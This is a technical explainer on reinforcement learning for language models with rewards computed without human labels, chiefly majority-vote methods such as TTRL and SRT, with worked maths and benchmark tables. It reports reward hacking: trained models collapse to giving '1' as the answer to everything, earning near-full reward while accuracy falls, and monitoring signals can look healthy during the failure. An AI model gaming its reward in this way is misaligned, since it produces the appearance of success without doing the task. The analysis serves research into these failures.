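# Rewards without human labels: training language models on consensus, synthesised references and frozen earlier policies

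## How reinforcement learning scores answers, and what can replace the answer key

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 came from this method.

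The reward usually depends on people, who write the answer keys to mathematics problems, write the tests that programs have to pass, or compare two responses and mark the better one. Since 2025 a number of research groups have tried to compute the reward from the model's own outputs instead, for instance by treating the model's most frequent answer as the right one. Voting adds no outside information, so training on the result could simply reinforce the model's mistakes. This happened in some experiments, but in others the model improved nearly as much as it would have with an answer key.

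### One training step

The model under training is the policy: for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. The usual training algorithm in this line of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Each rollout then gets an advantage, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

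$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one problem and three of them reach the correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the correct rollouts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. The advantages sum to zero, so a step shifts probability from the wrong rollouts to the correct ones. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the update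 reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rare.

GRPO also stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved too far in one round of updates, typically more than 20% from its old value. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues point out that this limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be. In their first runs, the responses within some groups soon became nearly identical, so they raised the upper limit to 28%. Those runs used a real answer key, so some sharpening, meaning a shift of probability towards responses the model already favours, occurs even when the model isn't scored against its own output.

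The model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Yu and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until every group in the batch contains both correct and wrong answers. When they added this step, the last in a series of changes, their model's score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) fairly objects that the discarded prompts include the hardest ones, and that training drifts towards problems of medium difficulty.

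### The KL penalty

The original version of GRPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. This discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are identical. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy has doubled a token's probability relative to the reference model, $q$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. If it has halved the probability, $q$ is 2 and the estimate is 0.31. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the estimate by 0.04 to get the penalty.

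Many later recipes leave the penalty out, among them *DAPO* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). *DAPO* argues that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. That argument is easier to accept when there is an answer key, because trusted answers can still correct a policy that has drifted far. When the reward comes from the policy's own outputs, the penalty may be one of the few things that still tie training to a fixed point.

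### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

In mathematics, a program can extract the final answer from a rollout and compare it with the gold answer, the trusted reference answer that came with the problem. The result of that comparison is the gold reward. A solution can pass this check despite wrong reasoning if its final answer is right, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

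A person might ask whether to stop a blood-pressure tablet that makes them dizzy. Dozens of different replies would be good, so a program can't score them by matching them against a stored string. Developers often write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether the reply warns against stopping suddenly or asks about other medicines, and have another language model check the reply against it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes a medical system of this type, Baichuan M2, which pairs a simulated patient with a rubric generator. They still count its reward as human-grounded, because medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine what the evaluator rewards.

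Most experiments on rewards without labels use checkable tasks, and the same few datasets recur:

- MATH-500 holds 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems. Lightman and colleagues used the other 4,500 test problems for training and kept these for evaluation.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 difficult problems a year, all with whole-number answers.
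- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions, are the easier contests from which students qualify for AIME.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each; researchers mostly use a harder selection from it, GPQA-Diamond.
- DAPO-Math-17K is a training set of about 17,000 problems that Yu and colleagues collected from the web and from competition sites. A language model rewrote questions so that every answer is an integer: where the answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asks for $a+b+c$.

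Pass@1 is the expected accuracy of a single response. Avg@k estimates it by sampling k responses per problem and averaging their accuracy. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k responses, which need not be an absolute majority. Avg@k and maj@k can differ greatly. In the group of eight above, three responses are correct, so avg@8 is 37.5% whatever the wrong answers are. If the five wrong responses all give different answers, the correct answer wins with three votes and maj@8 is 100%. If four of the five agree, their answer wins and maj@8 is 0%.

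AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single pass through the exam gives a noisy score. Yu and colleagues report avg@32, the average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) does the same for AIME and AMC. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling, but the score still depends on only 30 problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* also reports the best-performing checkpoint (saved state of the model) from each run. This matters more for a method meant to need no labels, because choosing a checkpoint by test accuracy requires the answer key.

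### Why labels run short

The most obvious reason to avoid human labels is their cost. Lightman and colleagues had people judge 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions. More human labels were too expensive for the controlled comparisons they then wanted to make between training methods, so they used their large reward model to label data for smaller reward models.

The other reason is that people may be unable to judge the answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that reliable answers become harder to get as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Yang and colleagues add that evaluators of very hard tasks may need a model's help to find errors.

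Neither reason applies strongly to competition mathematics, where the answers already exist. Researchers use it because they can hide the answer key during training and then check against it to see what went wrong. But this means that a success on MATH-500 is a success on the kind of task that needs the method least.

### From voting to training

Trusting agreement began as a way to get better answers from a model that was already trained. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions per question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% without any further training. They explain that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.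 Accuracy was also higher when more of the samples agreed, so a weak majority was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, normalised for length, produced 74.1%. This was no better than counting every vote equally, because the model rated nearly all its solutions as about equally likely. For this model at least, agreement between samples provided information that its confidence in any single sample did not.

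In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used majority voting to produce training data. They sampled 32 solutions per training question from the same model, kept every solution that reached the most common answer, right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Single-response accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly matching the 74.4% that voting had achieved before training. Accuracy with voting rose to 82.1%. Wrong majorities did limited damage because fewer solutions tended to agree on them, so they added fewer bad examples to the data. After training, the model voted best at a sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 1.2, against 0.7 before. Huang and colleagues attributed this to a narrowing of the output distribution, also known as sharpening.

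Their labels came from the original model and stayed fixed, and the model trained only on solutions to imitate. In 2025 researchers moved the vote inside the reinforcement-learning loop. Notably, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the vote from the current policy as training goes on. Rollouts that disagree with the vote now get negative advantages, and the labels can improve or deteriorate with the model. In long runs, true accuracy sometimes falls permanently while the measured reward stays high, a failure called collapse.

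### Four substitutes for the gold reward

A pseudo-reward is any reward computed without a gold answer or a human rating. The simplest kind takes the most common answer in a group of samples as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Each sample gets 1 if its answer matches and 0 if not. This requires short final answers that a program can extract and compare. Two free-text replies about blood-pressure tablets are unlikely to match word for word, so there may be no most common answer. Wang and colleagues noted this limitation in 2022 and suggested that voting could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two responses agree.

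Another substitute for the answer key is a pseudo-reference, a full response either selected from several rollouts or newly written from them. Each rollout's score depends on how well it matches the pseudo-reference. This method works on open-ended tasks, but it needs a judge to assess the match.

An anchor is a frozen or slowly updated copy of the model that supplies the labels, references or scores while the policy changes. It is meant to keep the scoring standard from shifting along with the policy. The reference model in the KL penalty is also a frozen copy, but it only limits how far the policy drifts and does not determine which answers earn a reward. An anchor can be combined with either of the other methods, since a frozen copy can supply the consensus answer or write the reference.

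Confidence-based rewards, the fourth kind, are computed from the model's probabilities within a single rollout. One version rewards low entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on a few candidates for each next token. Another rewards the log-probability of the whole response. He and colleagues divide rewards drawn from the model itself into "certainty-based" and "ensemble-based" ones, and trace the confidence-based kind to older techniques in image classification. This kind serves mainly as a comparison for the others, because it shows what happens when training rewards confidence directly.

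Two measures describe the quality of pseudo-rewards based on a label. Label accuracy is the share of prompts whose pseudo-label equals the gold answer. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the gold reward. In the earlier example, three of eight rollouts are correct. If the five wrong answers all differ, the vote gives the right label and all eight rewards are right. If four of them agree, the label is wrong and so are seven of the eight rewards. The four matching wrong rollouts get a 1, the three correct ones get a 0, and the remaining wrong rollout correctly gets a 0.

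On a harder problem, suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, two share an answer and the other six are all different. The vote makes the shared answer the label, so those two rollouts wrongly get a reward of 1 and the other six correctly get 0. Although 75% of the rewards are right, the two rollouts that share a mistake have an advantage of +1.73 each, and the policy moves towards their answer. With the answer key, all eight would have scored 0 and the group would not have changed the policy.

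## Majority vote on unlabelled test questions: TTRL

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues released in April 2025, is a GRPO run in which majority voting replaces the answer key. The model trains on the questions of the test itself, without their answers, and afterwards takes the same test. For each question, a training step works like this:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions. The sampling temperature is 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and for models already trained to reason at length.
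2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the policy on those 32 solutions.

Each time a question is repeated, a new vote is taken over the updated policy's answers. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME 2024, because small and difficult sets need more repetition. The 80 passes through the 30 AIME questions produced 153,600 solutions.

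TTRL adapts a model to one batch of questions. This suits someone who has a fixed set of hard problems and no answers, but the scores aren't comparable with those of a model that hasn't trained on the questions. Zuo and colleagues concede this when they compare TTRL with models trained on thousands of labelled problems.

Without an answer key, the model can't memorise the right answers, but it could memorise its own guesses. To check for this, TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy rose on the other benchmarks too, so at least part of the improvement wasn't specific to the training questions.

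### Results by model

The table gives single-response accuracy before and after training, in percent. Zuo and colleagues averaged accuracy over 16 responses per question, or four for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, whose responses are much longer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
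| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking mode off) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | – |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
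| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score more than tripled. The Llama and Mistral models mostly gained less, and Mistral-Nemo went from solving almost nothing on AIME to solving nothing. These weaker results are important because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even under random rewards, so Qwen's gains alone wouldn't show that the majority vote caused the improvement.

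Zuo and colleagues also write that TTRL "naturally scales" with model size, but the evidence is mixed. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math did far better than the 1.5B version, but Qwen2.5-32B ended within three points of Qwen2.5-7B on all three mathematics benchmarks. The choice of training algorithm made little difference on MATH-500, where two alternatives to GRPO produced almost the same learning curves.

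Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model finishing its answers properly. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 370 of the MATH-500 questions. A program could find no final answer in 33% of the original model's responses. After training, this fell to 1.8%, and the average response shrank from 1,103 tokens to 683. As long as the vote counts only readable answers, a response without one earns 0 whether the label is right or wrong. The model therefore learns to finish with an answer even on questions where the label is wrong.

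The original model had also answered 330 of the 370 questions correctly at least once in 32 attempts. Most of the additional correct responses after training were on those 330 questions, so TTRL largely increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already find.

The AIME results with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy score was 20.0% both before and after TTRL, although its score with random sampling doubled, so its typical response improved but its single best guess did not. The 7B model's greedy score did rise, from 16.7% to 43.3%. Zuo and colleagues got similar scores in three repeat runs with an early version of the code: 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, or 13, 13 and 14 questions out of 30.

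### Beating the initial vote

TTRL raised single-response accuracy above the accuracy of the initial majority vote, whereas Huang and colleagues only came close to it in 2022 when they trained on fixed majority labels. On MATH-500, the majority answer among 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for 66.4% of questions before TTRL training. After training, a single response was right 83.4% of the time. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote among 16 responses.

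Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting. A better policy produces better votes, which become better labels for the next pass. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the first vote on a question is wrong, the reward favours the wrong answer, and any correction has to come from training on other questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this correction happens because wrong labels on different questions push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the correct signal adds up.

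AIME, the source of the headline result, provides much weaker evidence of improvement beyond the initial vote. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on 37% of the questions, so a model that only learned to give that majority answer every time would have scored 37%. The trained model scored 40.2%, a difference of one question.

### Comparison with training on the true answers

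To estimate an upper bound, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true test answers as labels. The learning curve was only slightly better than TTRL's. Shen and colleagues later made the same comparison for more models and question sets, and TTRL's gains were close to those with true labels in only some cases. The last column below gives TTRL's gain as a share of the gain with true labels.

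| Model | Questions | Before | TTRL | True labels | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 (370 questions) | 21.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH, hardest level (600) | 69.4 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 (30) | 14.0 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 58% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AMC 2023 (40) | 46.1 | 56.1 | 64.6 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC 2023 (40) | 12.4 | 49.5 | 88.2 | 49% |

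The Llama comparison is probably too demanding, because a model that goes from 12% to 88% on 40 contest questions after seeing each about 30 times with its answer has probably memorised some of the answers. But the TTRL run also has a problem, which is that the model became almost completely consistent. After training, a single response was right 49.5% of the time, and at least one of 32 responses was right on 50.0% of the questions, so the model was right almost every time on half the questions and never on the rest.

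### The "lucky hit"

On AIME, almost two thirds of the initial labels were wrong, yet the model improved. Zuo and colleagues explain this with what they call the "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take a question with a wrong pseudo-label. Let $m$ be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and $c$ the share that are correct. As in the earlier example with eight rollouts, both kinds get the wrong reward and all other rollouts correctly get 0. For this question, then,

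$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - m - c$$

When the majority answer is wrong, correct rollouts lower reward accuracy because they receive a reward of 0. He et al. use a correct minority answer that receives 0 as an example of a "lucky hit", but it is a reward error.

Suppose 10 of 64 solutions share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are wrong in other ways. The label is wrong, but those 50 still get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 50/64, or 78%. It is this high because the mistakes are scattered. Shen and colleagues give an example in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. Only those 4 get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%.

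When the label is right, every reward is right. Over a whole benchmark with label accuracy $L$, reward accuracy is therefore

$$1 - (1 - L)(\bar{m} + \bar{c})$$

where the bars denote averages over the wrongly labelled questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, Zuo and colleagues measured an initial label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92%. Solving for the bracket gives 0.08/0.63, or about 13%. On a typical wrongly labelled question, then, the majority answer and the correct answer together made up only about an eighth of the rollouts. This fits their other measurement, that the most frequent answer accounted for 16.6% of all responses, if majorities were larger on the questions where the vote was right.

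The lucky hit is real, but a reward accuracy of 92% is only about five points better than a rule that gives every response a reward of 0. The model was right in about 13% of its responses, so that rule would have been accurate about 87% of the time. The model would have learned nothing from it, since the advantages are all zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. Zuo and colleagues remark that weaker models can get more accurate rewards. That is true, but mainly because nearly all of a very weak model's responses are wrong and should get a reward of 0.

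The effect also fades during training, because the responses concentrate on fewer answers and $m$ grows. If all rollouts for a wrongly labelled question agree, none of their rewards is right, and if this happens on every such question, overall reward accuracy falls to label accuracy. In the AIME run, reward accuracy dropped from 92% but stayed above 75%. Shen and colleagues measured 61% at the end of their AIME run with Qwen3-1.7B. Once a whole group agrees on a wrong answer, its advantages are all zero, so that question's own reward cannot correct the mistake.

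### Where the positive rewards go

Reward accuracy weights every rollout equally, but GRPO doesn't. In the example with 10 matching wrong answers out of 64, suppose the 32 solutions kept for training have the same proportions. Each solution with the majority answer then gets an advantage of +2.32 and every other solution gets −0.43, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. Lucky hits on a wrongly labelled question lower the probability of many wrong answers, but they can't help the model towards the right one, because the update moves that probability to the wrong majority answer and also makes the few correct solutions less likely.

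This push grows as agreement among the responses falls. If 40 of the 64 solutions had shared the majority answer, each would have had an advantage of only +0.77. This weighting suits labels from a true answer key, but when the labels come from voting, it gives the most weight to the least reliable ones. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that for Qwen3-4B-Base, the chance of the majority answer being right fell almost linearly with its vote count.

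Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tried removing this normalisation. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. The gains are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. The AIME difference is less than two questions, and the scores with normalisation are identical to those in the original TTRL paper, so they may not come from a matched run.

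The share of positive rewards that go to wrong answers is much more informative than overall reward accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that 4,363 of 60,546 positive rewards, or 7%, went to wrong answers in the TTRL run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. With Llama on AMC, it was 14,571 of 30,281, or 48%. TTRL came closest to the results of training with true labels in the first of these runs and fell furthest behind them in the second.

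Shen and colleagues give an example from the MATH-500 run. The model has to find the smallest whole number $x$ for which $\sqrt{x-1}/(x-2)$ is defined. The correct answer is 1, but 3 is a common wrong answer. After TTRL, all 32 sampled responses gave 3.

A simpler explanation for the improvement on AIME is that the model became reliable on the questions where the initial vote was already right. There were about 11 of these among the 30 questions, and every reward on them was correct. Answering those 11 reliably would account for nearly all of the gain, without lucky hits on the other 19.

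### Multiple-choice questions

Mistakes can scatter widely only if there are many possible answers, as on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a four-option question gets a wrong label, the only rollouts that get a lucky hit are those that chose one of the other two wrong options. Neither option can have more votes than the majority option, so together they hold at most two thirds of the votes, which limits reward accuracy on that question to 67%. It gets that high only if no rollout is correct and the three wrong options are tied.

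Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* by running TTRL on the same AMC questions in their original free-form format and with four answer options, using the same model and training procedure. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed. Reward accuracy exceeded label accuracy by 0.246 in the free-form run and by 0.001 in the multiple-choice run. By the formula above, a gap that close to zero means that on wrongly labelled questions almost every rollout chose either the majority option or the correct one.

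This is the best evidence that scattered mistakes protect training, since the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. Scattering limits how many rollouts are rewarded for a wrong answer, which is a more modest benefit than providing reliable rewards.

It also helps to explain the results on GPQA, another four-option test, where the changes ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points, far less than on the mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 29.1% to 27.7%, a difference of fewer than three of the 198 questions, which may be noise. But guessing would score 25%, so the model's initial votes contained little information. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting did harm on most GPQA-Diamond problems for small models from two families (56.6% of problems for one and 65.7% for the other).

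On four sets of multiple-choice medical questions, Fan and colleagues found that TTRL raised the average single-response accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 67.1%. The model's responses became much less varied and gave the same answer more often, but the accuracy of its majority vote hardly changed.

### Easy and hard questions

Zuo and colleagues expected TTRL to fail where the model knows too little about the task. To test this, they split MATH-500 by its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. From the easiest level to the hardest, the gains were 45.4, 43.2, 40.0, 26.2 and 16.8 points.

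The trend supports them, but the easy levels also had more to gain from tidier answers. Before training, the model scored lower on the easiest questions (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624, so some of the 45-point gain probably came from the model learning to end its responses.

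Average scores also hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each question through training for three models. Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of the questions, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

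Comparing 21.6% with 0.7% somewhat understates the benefit of TTRL, because a question that the model used to solve occasionally and now solves every time doesn't count as newly solved. Making such answers consistent is the main way TTRL helps. The Llama model's average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so either many of the losses were small or the gains elsewhere were large.

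More worryingly, they found that on the MATH-500 questions Llama ended up getting worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the last third. Many of these questions therefore started with a correct label that the model lost during training.

### Failed runs and how to notice them

Zuo and colleagues also report two attempts on AIME that failed because of a badly chosen temperature or batch size. In both, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout, so its answers never became consistent. For difficult benchmarks, they recommend a temperature of 1.0 to increase exploration, and more passes through the data.

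Someone using TTRL as intended has no answer key, so they can't use test accuracy to tell that a run has failed. Zuo and colleagues suggest monitoring the entropy, the average reward and the share of responses that give the majority answer. Persistently high entropy would have revealed both of their failed runs. A model that is settling on wrong answers is much harder to detect this way, because its entropy falls and its reward and agreement rise, as in a successful run. After enough training, accuracy can collapse while all three measures still suggest that training is going well.

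## Longer training on majority votes: Self-Rewarded Training

TTRL trains a model on a few hundred questions at most and tests it on the same ones. Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), released a month later in May 2025, applies nearly the same reward to larger training sets and tests the model on problems it hasn't seen. Its developers wanted to know how long a model can keep improving from its own votes.

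SRT's main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It generates 32 solutions per problem, and each solution that reaches the majority answer earns a reward of 1, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. SRT uses REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) instead of GRPO, so a solution's advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of the other 31. If 10 of the 32 solutions share the majority answer, each of those gets 1 − 9/31, or +0.71, and every other solution gets −0.32. GRPO would give the ten +1.48, because it also divides by the standard deviation. That division gives weak majorities extra weight in TTRL, but SRT omits it, so it can't be what makes SRT fail.

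### Early gains

The developers trained on three sets of problems: about 12,000 from MATH, the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO. They measured avg@32 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, training on majority votes matched training on gold rewards on all three sets. It continued to match for the whole run on MATH, and did as well or better over 10 passes on the old AIME problems. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell on every test, while the run with gold rewards kept improving. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on the old AIME problems.

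"Kept pace" slightly overstates how well majority-vote training does in general. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems with each kind of reward. If a majority-vote run later collapsed, they report its best checkpoint, chosen using a labelled validation set. The table gives single-response accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Before | Majority vote | Gold reward |
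|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC | 22.4 | 38.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MATH-500 | 46.9 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | AMC | 20.8 | 29.8 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 17.5 | 21.7 | 22.9 |

Training on majority votes matched training on gold rewards for the Llama model, where neither helped much. For the two Qwen models, majority votes gave between 59% and 90% of the gain from gold rewards, even when labels were used to choose the best stopping point.

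### How a run collapses

In the DAPO run, the pseudo-reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same time, and accuracy on the held-out tests dropped suddenly. The entropy of the outputs also rose sharply. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols and a boxed answer of 1.

One prompt was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. Before training, the model found that 44 is the largest integer whose square is below 2023 and started checking for divisibility by 5, an approach that leads to the correct answer, 8. After 1,200 training steps, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

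Ye and colleagues tracked the final answers during a majority-vote training run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Over the last 50 steps, nearly every answer to every problem was "1". The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2 that includes one point for a readable final answer, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the problems have 1 as their answer, so a model that always answered "1" would be about as accurate.

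This can happen while the reasoning stays readable. When Ye and colleagues measured the KL divergence separately for the reasoning and the answer, it rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. In one of their examples, the model trained on majority votes has to add the positions of two vertical asymptotes. It correctly finds them at −2/3 and −1, which gives −5/3, but then reports a different number as its final answer.

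### Why one answer to everything earns full reward

With many rollouts per prompt, the average majority-vote reward on a prompt is simply the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. Writing $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \pi(a \mid x)\right]$$

apart from the KL penalty. The correct answer $a^*(x)$ doesn't appear in this expression. Training on gold rewards maximises $\mathbb{E}_x[\pi(a^*(x) \mid x)]$ instead. A model that solves every problem scores 1 on both. A model that always answers "1" also scores 1 on the majority-vote objective, but on the gold objective it scores only the share of problems whose answer is 1.

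Both models earn the maximum reward from the vote, so training approaches whichever is easier to reach. On easy problems, most rollouts are already correct, so full agreement takes only a small change. On hard problems, the answers are scattered, and learning one stock answer for every prompt is easier than learning the mathematics. The SRT paper gives much the same explanation for why training collapsed on DAPO but not on the easier MATH problems. DAPO's integer-only answers may also have contributed to the collapse, since "1" has the right form for every problem.

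Ye and colleagues describe how a stock answer could spread. Suppose "1" wins the vote on a few problems where the model has no good idea. The update makes "1" more likely on those problems and slightly more likely on all the others, because the same parameters produce every answer. "1" then wins more votes, and each win makes it more likely still. Because these wrong labels all favour the same answer, Wilson and colleagues' argument that wrong labels on different questions largely cancel out does not apply.

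Once collapse is well advanced, correct answers can't easily reverse it. If 31 of 32 rollouts give the answer "1" and the other is correct, RLOO assigns the correct rollout an advantage of −1 and each of the others +0.03. If all 32 give "1", every advantage from the vote is zero. Only the KL penalty then still pulls the policy back towards the original model, and it was too weak to prevent collapse in these runs.

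Ye and colleagues show that policies already close to the collapsed state are drawn into it. This is weaker than their claim to have proved that majority voting inevitably leads to a single shared answer, because it doesn't show that every run gets there. Their derivation also treats the final answer as one choice from a fixed list and sets the KL penalty aside in the key steps.

The problem also occurs outside voting and mathematics. In an open-ended writing task, Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for low entropy in the part of its output that it marked as the answer. Eventually, its answer to nearly every prompt was three dots.

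### Collapse on other models and datasets

Later experiments found that training on majority votes can fail even on moderately difficult problems such as MATH, where SRT's runs were stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority voting on MATH for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which SRT's developers had found stable on MATH, for 10 passes through their 7,500 problems. Its validation accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, slightly below where it began. This is a far milder failure than answering "1" to everything. Ye's group and SRT's developers used different algorithms and numbers of rollouts, so comparing their results doesn't show which setting matters.

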